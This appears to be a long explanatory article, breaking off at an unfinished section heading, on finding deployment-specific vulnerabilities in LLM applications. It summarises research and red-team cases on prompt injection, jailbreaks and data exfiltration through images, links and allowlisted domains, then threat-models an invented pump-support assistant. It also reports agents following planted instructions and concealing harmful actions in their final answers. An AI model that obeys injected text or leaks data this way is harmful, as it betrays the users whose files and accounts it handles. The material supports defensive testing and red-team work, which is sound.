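# Finding vulnerabilities specific to a deployed AI system

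## What a company adds when it deploys a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to customers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning how a fairly small number of general-purpose models supports a wide range of applications. The company that builds an application adds what its own business needs, such as standing instructions, product manuals, a link to the order database, and perhaps permission to open files or send email. A deployed system is the model together with the prompts, data, tools, permissions and interface around it.

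A weakness in the general model carries over to every application that uses it, so testers can try known attack strings on any system. These are published prompts, or close variants of them, that have misled models before. But an application can also create weaknesses that the model alone did not have. NIST gives the exposure of a company's own data as an example. A deployment-specific vulnerability is a weakness that exists because of a feature, data source or permission of one deployed system.

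### How the model's input comes together

The application is ordinary software that assembles the model's input anew for each request. The input usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave, followed by the user's message. Many systems also perform retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages in a document store that match the question and the application copies them into the input. In an example from NIST, a financial assistant's input contains the developer's request for concise answers, an earlier exchange about a company's net income, a new question about operating cash flow, and extracts from documents on the company's results.

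Tools add more text to the model's input. A tool is a function that the application offers to the model, such as looking up the weather, opening a file or running a command. The model cannot run the function itself, so it writes text in an agreed format that names the function and supplies the details. The application then runs the function, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. A system in which a model chooses and carries out actions in this way is called an agent.

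OpenAI's guide to the input format of its gpt-oss models includes a complete example. It starts with a system message that gives the date and the desired amount of reasoning. Next is the developer's message, which most people would call the system prompt, with an instruction on tone and a list of functions. The remaining items are the user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to the weather function, and the function's reply of 20 degrees and sunny. The model receives all six items as a single string before it writes an answer. Special marker tokens open and close each item and name its role. The guide ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Even with these markers, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's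 *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a software library that runs such models.

### The missing line between instruction and data

The model learned in training to rank the system prompt above tool results, but no separate mechanism prevents a sentence in a tool result from having the same effect as one in the system prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary. NIST likewise traces many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

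Older technologies had the same fault, and engineers fixed it in some of them. Telephone networks once carried control commands on the same line as voices, so a caller could interfere with the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a comparable problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers deal with it using parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input arrives. This works because SQL, the database language, has a grammar that a program can check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from content.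 Models also learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that comparing the two is dangerous because people with a background in web security may then expect an equally complete remedy. A model only ever predicts the next token, and he thinks it quite possible that no remedy will ever be total. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its privileges on their behalf.

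*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how well models keep instructions and data apart. Each of its 9,160 test items combines a task, some data, and a harmless extra question whose answer contains a telltale word. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the extra question asks what a group of crows is called (a "murder"). The researchers put the extra question first among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and then in the data, where the model should only classify its sentiment along with the rest of the passage. Among the items where the telltale word appears when the question is in the instructions, the separation score is the share where the word no longer appears when the question is in the data. If a model answered 1,000 of the questions as instructions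 and still answered 600 of them as data, it would score 0.4.

None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation. Better prompts and fine-tuning either did little to improve separation or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are of limited interest now, but the test has the advantage that it involves no attacker. The paper also describes a simulated email client whose model was instructed to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. When an ordinary note about a team event asked its recipient to send a confirmation, the model sent one.

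Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect which role it assigns to a piece of text. The training texts were identical except for their role markers, so the classifiers could learn only what the markers do. When the researchers applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening, they found that the style of the text outweighed its role markers. With the correct markers, the passages of model reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Without any markers, the figure was 83%. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and those passages registered as user text with a probability of only 2%.

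This result comes from one conversation with one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern for user-style text in other models. In their 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Models do not obey every command they come across. In another of the experiments, plain commands hidden in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models. But this resistance is a tendency of the model, and nobody can rely on it as they would on a parameterised query.

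It is not yet known whether a future model could have a proper boundary between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, but only for designs that represent instructions and data in the same way and enforce no separation between them. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to remove that condition by rotating the numerical representation of data tokens, so that the model receives them in a different form from instructions. Its models separated the two better than ordinary models did, but they don't guarantee separation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* concludes that, for systems in use today, any separation has to come from outside the model.

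### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The two attacks are easily confused, and sources disagree on how they relate. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely cited list of software risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one method of reaching it.

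Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A request to forward a file is not harmful in itself, but it is an attack when it comes from a stranger's email rather than from the user. Zverev and colleagues point out that training focused on rejecting harmful prompts does not address this problem, which depends on where an instruction comes from.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the model reads while working, such as a manual, an email or a file, and may never use the system. In David C's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, and the recruiter's software passes the CV to a model. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of indirect injection, because the attacker gains access to the user's data and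 tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking as indirect injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

### Text in the input and text in the weights

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A conversation seems continuous only because the application resends the earlier turns each time, as described in OpenAI's guide. Text in the input, including a retrieved passage, therefore affects only one request unless the application supplies it again. But the document a passage came from, such as a manual page, stays in the store until somebody removes it, and can enter the input of any number of requests in the meantime.

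Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen texts. It changes the weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Once a company has fine-tuned a model on its internal documents, they influence its response to every request, even though none of their text appears in the input. This makes mistakes harder to undo. If a company deletes a page from the document store, the next request runs without it, provided no copy remains in an earlier conversation or another file. Deleting a document from the training folder, however, doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. According to NIST, exact removal requires retraining, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state. Approximate methods adjust the weights instead, but offer weaker guarantees.

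### An invented example: the pump manufacturer's assistant

A hypothetical company makes industrial pumps and runs a support assistant for its customers. The assistant retrieves passages from the company's proprietary manuals. The company has fine-tuned the underlying model on closed support tickets. The assistant also has tools for reading and writing files in a case folder, which holds customers' uploads and the notes on their cases.

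A technician at a waterworks writes that a pump vibrates and shuts itself off a few minutes after starting. The application begins the input with the system prompt, which tells the assistant to answer from the manuals, keep notes on the case, and never pass one customer's details to another. It then adds a description of the file tools. The search program finds two passages, one on low pressure at the pump's inlet and one from a troubleshooting page, and the application adds both to the input next to the technician's message.

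The model first produces a call to open a sensor log that the technician has uploaded. The application opens the file, appends its contents and calls the model again. In the log, the inlet pressure falls before each shutdown. The model produces a second call, to save a short note in the case folder, and then advises the technician to check the inlet strainer for a blockage. The model learned to put the strainer first from fine-tuning, not from either passage, because a blocked strainer had been the cause in a great many closed tickets.

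Although nothing went wrong here, the sequence that produced the answer contained text from the developer, the manual, the technician, a sensor and the model itself.

Suppose that some months earlier another customer reported a similar fault, and a technical writer copied the description from that ticket into the troubleshooting page because it put the symptoms well. If the description also contained a sentence written for the assistant, that sentence is now part of the manual. The search program may fetch it for the waterworks technician, and the application will place it beside the genuine guidance. The person who wrote it never had direct access to the manuals, but the right to file a ticket gave them write access, the ability to put text into a source the model will later read or be trained on. The publishing process failed first, by giving a stranger's words the standing of company documentation.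 The model can then follow those words as an instruction because it separates instructions from data only weakly.

Once closed, the same ticket may also enter the next round of fine-tuning, and correcting the manual page would not remove it from the training data. Uploads reach the model more directly, since their contents join the input as soon as the assistant opens them. An attack route is a path from a source an attacker can write to, through the model, to a harmful action or disclosure. In this system, such a route might run from the ticket through the manual page and the model to the file tools, and end with another customer's log being disclosed to someone who should not see it.

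### What a red team does

The company has to test whether such a route works in practice. It can use a red team, a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the harm that would matter and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the pump manufacturer, that harm might be the leaked log, and the team would then ask who can put text where the assistant will read it. Microsoft's red team, whose work the paper describes, also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

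A benchmark is a fixed collection of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. It is easy to repeat and puts different models on the same scale, which is hard to do with a red team's findings. However, it measures only what somebody chose beforehand. A benchmark of harmful requests, run on the pump manufacturer's model alone, would give a score for refusals but would not test the troubleshooting page. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who draw on work with more than 100 products, report that applications built on the same model can be open to very different attacks. CAISI adds that a new system may withstand the attacks in earlier tests and still have weaknesses of its own, which real attackers are free to look for.

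A weakness that a red team discovers can also become an item in the next benchmark. Fixing these weaknesses is usually a separate job. At Microsoft, for example, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop mitigations.

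## What known attack strings show and what they miss

The pump manufacturer could start by testing its assistant with a collection of known attack strings. A program can send them unsupervised and return a score that the company can compare with other systems' scores. A good score is much less reassuring than it looks, partly because developers of models and filters have read the same collections.

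### Why a pass proves little

Defenders can see a published attack string as soon as attackers can, and it is among the first things defenders train and filter against. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind technical report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that the fixed strings in early tests had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025.

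Published attack strings are also a poor sample of the ones that work, because researchers often withhold strong attacks to prevent misuse. After a large competition described below, the organisers published 95 successful attacks. All had worked on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, and none had worked on any of the closed models. A company that ran those 95 strings on one of the same closed models could expect a nearly perfect score and would learn almost nothing from it.

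Passing a test built from known attack strings shows resistance to those strings and perhaps to close variants. A filter can do well by picking up their superficial features. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a purpose-built injection filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but 28% of attacks succeeded once a program rewrote them using earlier results. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, claims robustness only against attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. It also reports tests with a program that adapts attacks to the target. The program made no progress against most of the models and defences, but the paper warns that such a failure is not evidence of robustness.

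Even an accurate measure of a model's resistance to attack would not show how much harm a successful attack could do, which depends on what the system can access. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records, where the potential harm is clearly greater. The pump manufacturer's assistant has file tools, so a successful injection might expose another customer's log. Without those tools, the injection might corrupt an answer about a strainer.

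Attackers can also study the system they want to attack. A customer of the pump manufacturer can file a ticket, see how the assistant responds, and try again with different wording. The attacker Ma and colleagues simulate learns only whether the planted text worked. They consider this realistic because someone trying to divert payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive.

Such an attacker might learn which wording the model tends to obey, and that may be useful against every company that uses the model. The attacker might also learn that a description in a support ticket can end up in the troubleshooting manual, which is an attack route specific to one company. Knowing the route can make even an old string dangerous if the model still sometimes obeys it. Arguments for system-specific testing often merge these two kinds of knowledge. There is a good deal of experimental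 evidence on wording, and much less on routes.

### The CAISI hijacking study

In January 2025, CAISI published a study of how much difference new attack wording can make. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each of which gives an agent a set of simulated tools. In every scenario, the agent reads data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task from its user. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agents ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo's results.

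This model withstood the existing attacks much better than its predecessor had. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in Workspace and tested them on other Workspace tasks it had set aside, because the attacks could otherwise have worked only with the requests used to develop them. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time on this model, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

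CAISI next tried the new attacks in Travel, Slack and Banking, and they worked there too. It concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment they are attacking. The rise from 11% to 81% is a strong argument against relying on old strings. The transfer to other environments deserves as much weight, because it undercuts the idea that each system needs its own attacks. The team could have developed its attacks on one system and reused them on others running the same model, and if it had published them, they would have become known attack strings too.

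It is unclear whether the attacks worked because they were tailored to this model, since CAISI gave no results for them on other models. The attacks were also new, so some of their success may have come from developers not having trained against them yet.

The transfer result also has limits. All four environments belong to one framework, so they probably have more in common than the systems of a real bank and a real pump manufacturer. The framework also placed the attacker's text where the agent would read it, so the study couldn't show whether an outsider would find such a place in a working product, or how long that would take.

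CAISI's results for individual tasks are more directly relevant to what a system can reach. It extended AgentDojo with attacker tasks in three areas: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out user data in bulk, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied in all three. To make the first possible, CAISI had to give the agent a command line, so the most serious outcome depended on a tool that many assistants lack.

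CAISI also compared five attacker tasks, which ranged in severity from sending a stranger an innocuous email to emailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely by task. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and severe consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, though CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason. When CAISI attempted each task 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

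### What newer models show

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about two years old, so the 81% figure should not be applied to current models. Kurakin and colleagues tested more recent models, including four versions of Gemini and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Some of these had already resisted attacks by human experts very well. When researchers replayed successful attacks from a Gray Swan competition, the attacks worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

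Kurakin and colleagues built 100 artificial scenarios in which the model has tools from two unrelated fields. The model is finishing a task in one field when the last tool result includes an instruction to use a tool from the other. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the planted instruction is to record someone's vital signs in a health tracker.

The researchers made the attacker's requests harmless so that a model could not pass just by recognising harm and had to notice where the instruction came from. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's next turn called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

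The researchers used teams of AI agents to find the attacks. The agents proposed texts, received a score for each, and shared notes on what had worked. A text earned part of the score if it made the target model call the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents could build on partial successes. The agents found working attacks even against models that had seemed robust in public tests. All the models became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable, and the open-weight models did especially badly.

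Several factors besides adaptation could explain part of the difference between this result and the rate of under 1%. The attacker's goals had changed from harmful to harmless, the researchers had switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, and their agents saw more of the target's behaviour than most outsiders would. Still, a low success rate for replayed attacks does not mean that a model is immune.

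This experiment always put the planted text in the last tool result, so, like CAISI's, it tested the wording of attacks. It provides no evidence on whether one company's system has more entry points for attackers than another's.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions that award prize money for making agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model repeatedly broke the rules of its deployment.

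Most of the successful attacks were tailored to one goal and one model, but Zou and colleagues found that a substantial minority worked widely after small changes. One template that could hold almost any request succeeded on 58% of the goals with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. These models are now old, but the next competition produced the same mixture of tailored and reusable attacks.

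*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on that competition, which concentrated on indirect injection. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave a final answer that showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against even the most resistant model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

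These percentages are an upper bound for single-turn attacks, according to Dziemian and colleagues, and not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to discover or guess these things. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off additional filters. The researchers add that even a low rate matters for an agent that processes thousands of outside texts a day.

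The competition also provides the best evidence for the objection that attackers have little need to study a particular system. One participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks that presented the situation to the model as a simulation, and between them they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If an attack needs only a few changed words to work in half of a varied set of deployments, a red team may gain more from a collection of recent attacks than from weeks of studying one company. Such broad success also makes a shared weakness in how models follow instructions a more likely explanation than a separate fault in each system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise suggests that these attacks may exploit weaknesses common to several models.

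However, transfer was far from symmetrical. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. So even a large collection of strings from weak models is a poor test of a strong one. The techniques that worked best against tool-using agents were also mostly different from those that worked best against coding agents, so a red team would have to adapt even a good general collection to the type of agent it was testing.

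The organisers chose where each participant could insert text. This let them compare models on equal terms, but it meant that no participant had to find a way to get text into the system. The 21 scenarios show that the same wording can work in different deployments once an attacker has a way to insert it.

### Routes that a deployment creates

Some of the same experiments also give indirect evidence that the deployment matters. In the 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues found that attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, while attacks placed in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time. A test that sends every string through the chat window could therefore miss much of the danger. However, the scenarios for the two kinds of attack were not identical, so the route may not account for the whole difference.

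The 2026 results also varied with the kind of agent. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it called tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. But the two kinds of agent had different tasks, and participants could put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and let the content the agent read determine what it should do. For example, a technician might ask the pump manufacturer's assistant to carry out whatever the troubleshooting page recommends. How often customers make such requests depends on the product and its users, and can't be learned from a general collection of attack strings.

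In all of these studies, however, the researchers built the systems and decided where the attacker could write. People who test real products are a better source on attack routes that nobody created on purpose. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks aimed only at a model may not work on the product, and that tests which ignore the surrounding software will probably miss important weaknesses. They recommend combining simple techniques to attack the whole system.

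In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to find the names of an application's internal functions. It then placed an injection in material the model would read, which led the model to write a script calling those functions. Running the script sent out private user data. The team wrote all the injections by hand, and the last one would have been of little use without the function names.

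In another case, a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. A specially made video file could make the service contact internal resources that outsiders should not have been able to reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The flaw was in FFmpeg, so a list of prompts would never have revealed it, and even a perfectly robust language model would have made no difference.

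These cases show that real products have deployment-specific vulnerabilities, but not how common those are compared with weaknesses that a known string would expose. Bullwinkel and colleagues report experience and selected case studies, with no count comparing the two. They also mention several published jailbreaks that work well on a wide range of models, so someone could cite the same paper to defend using known strings.

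The paper cites *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) to support its preference for simple methods. A gradient here measures how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Researchers use gradients to construct inputs that a model will misjudge, which usually requires access to the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI failures for real incidents of this kind and found none.

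They then obtained data from a security company's machine-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a sample of 100 pages that appeared to be deliberate evasions, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. The sample would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have been uncertain about it. The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

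The study concerns phishing and spam detectors rather than language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted its title to say that real attackers "prompt engineer". Its argument about systems applies to language models more easily than its data do. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want descriptions of an attacker's goals and abilities to cover the whole system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly object that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

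But Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers choose the easiest method that achieves their goal, which is a reason to take known strings seriously. Copying a string takes almost no effort, while learning how a pump manufacturer turns tickets into manual pages takes patience, and few people will bother unless the customer data is valuable to them. Many attackers may therefore try published strings first, even if the worst outcome would come from someone who had studied the company.

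### What known strings are still good for

Testing with known strings is therefore a sensible minimum. A pass is weak evidence of security, but a failure matters because anyone who finds the same string can repeat the attack. The test can also help a company choose a model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 attacks, the success rate was 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Most of those attacks are not public, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because more of the strings came from weaker models. A difference that large would still matter to a buyer.

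Whether an attack string works can depend on where the tester puts it. The pump manufacturer could send its collection of strings through the chat, then place the same strings in a test copy of a manual page and in an uploaded log. If a string fails in the chat but works in the log, the company has used publicly available material to find a weakness in how its own system handles logs. If the string fails in all three places, a better-worded attack may still work.

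Known strings are most useful for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to see whether the change broke anything. Because the attacks stay the same, any difference in the score must come from the system or from chance. The same replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Changes to settings can matter too. Against Kimi K2, 30% of the attacks succeeded when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not. A company might turn off that reasoning to save money without thinking of it as a security decision.

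The pump manufacturer should therefore run its collection whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or a tool. It should also add every successful attack that its own red team finds. Those attacks would soon be the most valuable part of the collection, since they would test the manual, the tickets and the case folder.

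## Listing what the system reads, reaches and sends out

Before a red team attacks the pump manufacturer's assistant, the team needs to know where an attack could start and what the attack could achieve. Security engineers call this work threat modelling. The team lists the harms that would matter, every source of text the model reads and who can write to it, the data the model can reach and the actions it can take, and the ways information can leave the system. It then uses these lists to work out attack routes. Most of this takes only a spreadsheet and some conversations with the people who run the system.

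### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues set out the five headings under which Microsoft's red team describes its attacks. The system is the whole model or application under test. The actor is the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user. The third heading, tactics and techniques, covers the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and the ways of carrying them out, such as a jailbreak. The weakness is the fault that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that results.

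One example is an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer, who sends the user a message containing a hidden injection. The weakness is that the model poorly separates its developer's instructions from the contents of an email. The injection makes the assistant show the user a malicious link. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but the team starts planning from it, because a search that starts from a favourite attack method is less likely to find anything that matters outside the test. To judge which impacts are realistic, Bullwinkel and colleagues consider what the system can do and where people use it. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, will not follow instructions hidden in it, so testing the model with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

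Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance similarly recommends starting with the assets that need protection. Its examples include sensitive data, users' safety and users' trust in what the system tells them. The pump manufacturer might list three harms: one customer's log reaches another customer, somebody alters the notes on a case, or the assistant gives advice that damages a pump or injures a technician. Only the first is a data leak, so a team that considered only leaks could miss the third, which is the most dangerous.

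### Sources and the people who can write to them

The next list covers everything the model reads. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide for testers, recommends listing every outside input, including retrieved documents, tool output and messages from other agents, before testing begins. For a system with retrieval, the list should also include every way documents enter the store. The guide gives ordinary examples of realistic write access, such as editing a wiki, uploading a file to a shared drive or commenting on a ticket.

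Beside each source, the team records who can change its text. This is often someone other than the official owner, because people copy text from one place to another. The format of a source can matter too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts text and images. It usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as writing on an image. If the pump manufacturer's customers can upload photographs, those should have their own line in the list.

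Some sources of text that a system reads are easy to overlook, such as the name a user gives an assistant. In *From the AI Red Teaming Diary*, Dawid Nastaj (2025) describes a test he carried out for a bank as a consultant at the security company SecuRing. The bank's application let people create assistants by filling in a name, a description and an instruction. Nastaj first put a request for insulting text about the bank in the instruction field, and the assistant refused to act on it however he phrased his messages. When he added the request to the assistant's name, the assistant produced the text.

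Later in the test, he got the assistant to reveal its system prompt and learned why. The application placed the instruction field in the user's part of the input, where it had little authority, but copied the name into the system prompt. The failure was in the code that assembles the input. Whoever wrote it probably thought of the name as a label for people to read.

This is one case from a security company's blog, and Nastaj does not report how often the attack worked. But developers can easily create the same weakness by accident. If the pump manufacturer's application took each customer's company name from a registration form and put it in the system prompt to greet them, anyone who registered could write a few words into that prompt. To find such fields, a team has to look at a complete input as the application sends it to the model and trace every part back to the person who supplied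 it.

### What the model can reach and how information leaves

The team should record all the data and actions the tools permit, regardless of what the system prompt says. If the pump manufacturer's file tool can open every customer's files, all those files belong on the list. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a control that exists only in the system prompt does not hold against injection.

The ways data can leave the system are harder to list, because many of them have another purpose. For example, a model can write an image's address into its reply, with stolen data as part of the address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the whole address to the attacker's server. A link leaks data in the same way if the user clicks it.

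Tools that fetch information can also send it out. In 2025 a researcher showed that the search tool of an agent in Notion, a note-taking product, accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a search could send a list of clients to an outside server. Willison, a software developer whose blog collects such cases, also describes a January 2026 case involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. By default the agent could contact only a short list of internet domains, but the list included Anthropic's own service for developers, which the designers had not considered a route for sending data out. The security company PromptArmor built an attack that made the agent upload the user's files to that service, into an account the attacker controlled.

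### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a rule for checking the lists together. He warns against combining three properties in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak data. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model.

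To steal data this way, an attacker needs all three: untrusted content to carry instructions to the agent, private data to steal, and a way to get that data out. Users can create this combination themselves by connecting tools from several suppliers, even if each tool has only one or two of the properties. Willison argues that no supplier can protect them in that case.

In June 2025, Willison wrote that an attacker could easily trick any agent with all three properties. That may be less true of the best systems now. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, and in July 2026 none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent models in the agent's automatic mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that the agent could resist plausible setup instructions that led it to install a malicious software package. In any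 case, the trifecta shows where theft is possible, and testing is needed to find out how likely it is.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it and widens the third property, sending data out, to include changing anything. This would cover a planted sentence that makes the pump manufacturer's assistant overwrite the notes on a case. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta does not claim that the rule prevents misinformation in an answer, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That could be a serious omission for a company whose customers repair pumps based on those answers, and only the list of harms would reveal it.

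### The pump manufacturer's assistant as a table

The table below is a first attempt at the lists, assuming that the assistant can also convert units and that the chat page displays images.

| List | Entry | Who can write to it, or what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | System prompt | Developers |
| Source | Tool descriptions | Developers |
| Source | Manual pages | Technical writers |
| Source | Case notes | Support staff and the assistant |
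| Source | Chat message | Customers |
| Source | Uploaded files | Customers |
| Action | List file names | Shows which customers have cases |
| Action | Open a file | Exposes logs and notes |
| Action | Save or change a file | Alters the record of a case |
| Action | Convert a pressure reading | Nothing of value to an attacker |
| Way out | Reply in the chat | Reaches the customer who asked |
| Way out | File in the case folder | Reaches whoever opens it later |
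| Way out | Image or link in the reply | Reaches an outside server |

Six sources, four actions and three ways out make 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. According to the table, outsiders can write to only two of the sources, the chat message and the uploaded files, so the team can set the other four aside. It can also set aside one action, converting a pressure reading, because that harms nobody. This leaves 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations.

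But the table omits the closed support tickets, which are easy to overlook because they affect the model only through fine-tuning. Customers write the tickets, so outsiders can write to three sources and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to consider. When the team asks where else the tickets go, it finds that customers' words also reach the manual, which brings the count to 36, double the 18 in the original table. The case notes may also count, since the assistant writes some of them after reading a customer's upload. If they do, there are 45 combinations.

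The differences affect how many test runs the team needs. If the team tried each combination 25 times, as CAISI did with its attacker tasks, 18 combinations would take 450 runs and 45 would take 1,125.

Each combination is only a candidate, and some are useless to an attacker. Someone who plants a sentence in the manual gains little from a reply that appears in a stranger's chat. The count also leaves out attacks that need no way out, such as altering a note or corrupting a piece of advice. The team therefore has to go through the candidates, write down what each would achieve, and compare the results with the harms it named at the start. Four of the more worrying routes might look like this:

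| Source | Action | Way out | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Open a file | Reply in the chat | A customer reads another customer's log |
| Uploaded log, written by a contractor | Open a file | Image in the reply | The contractor's server receives details of the case |
| Manual page, copied from a ticket | Open a file | Link in the reply | The ticket's author collects data from customers who ask about the same fault and click |
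| Closed ticket, through fine-tuning | Save or change a file | File in the case folder | A note exposes details from another case |

Some of these routes are more plausible than others. The fine-tuning route works only if the model has learned a specific behaviour from a ticket, and it would be the slowest for an attacker to try. In the second route, the customer who uploads the log is the victim, so a list that recorded only who can upload files would identify the victim rather than the attacker.

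### How much to tell the testers

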